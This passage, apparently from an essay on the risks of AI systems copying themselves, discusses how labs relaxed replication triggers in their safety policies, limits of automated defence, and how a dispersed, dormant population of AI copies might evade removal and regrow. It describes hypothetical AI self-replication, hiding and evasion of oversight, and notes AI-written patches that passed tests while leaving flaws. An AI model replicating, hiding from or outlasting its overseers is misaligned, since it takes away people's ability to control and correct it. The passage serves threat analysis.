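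Even the shortest deadline for warning the authorities is long compared with laboratory copying times. If each round of copying took 50 minutes, a warning that took 24 hours to arrive would come after about 29 rounds. The warning would still be useful against a system that needed days to find each new machine, and other potential victims could use it to check their own servers for copies.

### A trigger that two companies dropped

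Anthropic and OpenAI once treated replication as a possible reason to strengthen their safeguards. Air and colleagues recount that Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy listed it among the abilities that would require ASL-3, a stricter set of security and deployment measures. Version 2.0 (2024) made it a "checkpoint" that didn't require those measures, and version 3.0 (2026) removed it from the ASL-3 thresholds. In 2025, OpenAI moved replication from its tracked categories, which can delay a release, to a list of research topics.

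Anthropic explained in 2024 that if a model reached the checkpoint, the company would test more and prepare safeguards faster, rather than automatically move to stricter ones. In its case for version 3.0, it said more generally that tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a threshold. OpenAI said it would track a category only if the harm was plausible, measurable, severe, new in kind, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. It listed replication among the areas that didn't yet meet those criteria.

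These reasons have some force. Copying alone does no damage, and much of the danger comes from skills such as hacking, which OpenAI still tracks. A company could also waste a lot of effort guarding a model that can install software on a rented server but can't pay for it.

The timing is harder to defend, because the companies relaxed the trigger while models' scores in replication tests were rising steeply. OpenAI's last criterion also seems to fit replication, since harm from a population of copies that nobody can fully remove would be hard to remedy. The change does not directly affect other companies' open-weight models, which neither policy ever covered.

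### Automatic defences

Defenders can automate too. Anthropic reported that Palo Alto Networks, a security company, had included over five times as many patches as usual in one release after using the Mythos model. It also reported that Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before, and that a bank had used the model to help stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million. If AI systems on both sides work at similar speeds, speed gives the attacker less of an advantage. Defenders can also see their own code and records, which an intruder usually has to discover.

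This objection is stronger for large companies that can write their own patches and install them automatically than for small firms or volunteer maintainers. An AI system looking for somewhere to run can choose machines whose owners are least able to protect them.

AI-written repairs also need checking. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet had ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 patch six serious and complicated flaws. The models rarely closed every known way of exploiting a flaw without changing how the software worked. Sometimes their patches passed the tests but left the underlying problem in place. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models, and six difficult flaws are a poor guide to ordinary repairs. Still, a failed repair can be worse than no repair if people believe it worked.

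Disconnecting machines automatically would be the nearest equivalent to the trading halts that steadied markets in 2010, but it would sometimes go wrong. Software that watched 10,000 machines and wrongly suspected one in a thousand each day would disconnect ten healthy machines a day, and a hospital might not tolerate even one. Many organisations therefore have a person approve each disconnection, which brings back the delay.

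Institutions have less and less time to respond to attacks. In 2022, criminals who broke into a network typically took over eight hours to pass their access to a second gang, which would then do the serious damage. By 2025, according to Kutscher, the median was 22 seconds, because the first gang often installed the second gang's tools as it broke in. Security teams could once leave a minor alert for an hour or two, but the second gang may now have access before they look at it.

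### Slow steps in the physical world

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that people and organisations set the pace at which AI changes the world. Hospitals, courts and factories adopt new methods slowly, whatever a model can do in a laboratory. They also distinguish a system's abilities from its power, and expect people to trust AI with important decisions only after it has proved reliable in less important ones.

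The most severe harms would probably leave institutions time to respond, because they depend on slow physical steps and other people's cooperation. An AI system trying to build a weapon would need materials, equipment and willing helpers, and getting each would take time and create witnesses. Running a thousand copies at a hundred times human speed wouldn't make a chemical delivery arrive sooner. Lasting control of an economy would require officials and companies to keep obeying the system for years.

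The argument is persuasive about harms that require building something, but less so about breaking things, because organisations have already connected physical equipment to computers. The NotPetya malware, for example, stopped work at Maersk's port terminals by disabling the company's computers. An intruder also doesn't have to earn trust gradually, since it can take over the access of a person or program that is already trusted. Some deployers also give AI systems access much faster than Narayanan and Kapoor would consider sensible.

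The worst outcomes require slow physical steps, so institutions have more time to prevent them than to prevent a week of heavy financial losses. The extra time helps only if somebody notices the early steps and, judging by the figures for espionage, a careful intruder might go undetected for months.

### When spread becomes a catastrophe

A system could spread widely without causing a catastrophe. Most people whose computers were infected with Conficker carried on as usual, as do most owners of television boxes in today's botnets. If a large population of AI copies consisted mostly of small models on poor hardware, they might send fraudulent messages and run up electricity bills for years, and people would treat them much like spam.

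Forty copies of an AI system with access to a hospital network could do more damage than 100,000 copies on television boxes, so counting infected machines would be a poor way for a government to judge how serious the threat is.

A nuisance can become more dangerous later, though, because a dispersed system can lie dormant. WannaCry happened to contain a kill switch, but Air and colleagues warn that a replicating agent on many machines would have "no single off switch". Moore and colleagues wrote in 2003 that if the Slammer worm had gone quiet after ten minutes, people would have needed hours or days just to identify the attack, and might never have found many of the infected machines. The worm's author could then have used those machines at any time.

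Removing most copies isn't enough if the rest can still spread. Suppose defenders remove 99% of 10,000 copies. If the remaining 100 doubled every five days, there would be 10,000 again in about 33 days.

An AI system that waits may also become more capable. Its harness could swap in a newer open-weight model that fits on the same hardware, so copies that were only a nuisance one year might be able to attack well-defended companies the next. Earlier worms could improve only if their authors sent them new code.

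A system that waits would also lose hidden copies as owners replace computers, reinstall software and close old accounts, usually without knowing that they have removed anything. If 2% of the copies disappeared each week and none were replaced, about 35% would be left after a year. At 5% a week, only about 7% would. The system could make up the losses by spreading again, but every new break-in would give somebody another chance to notice it.
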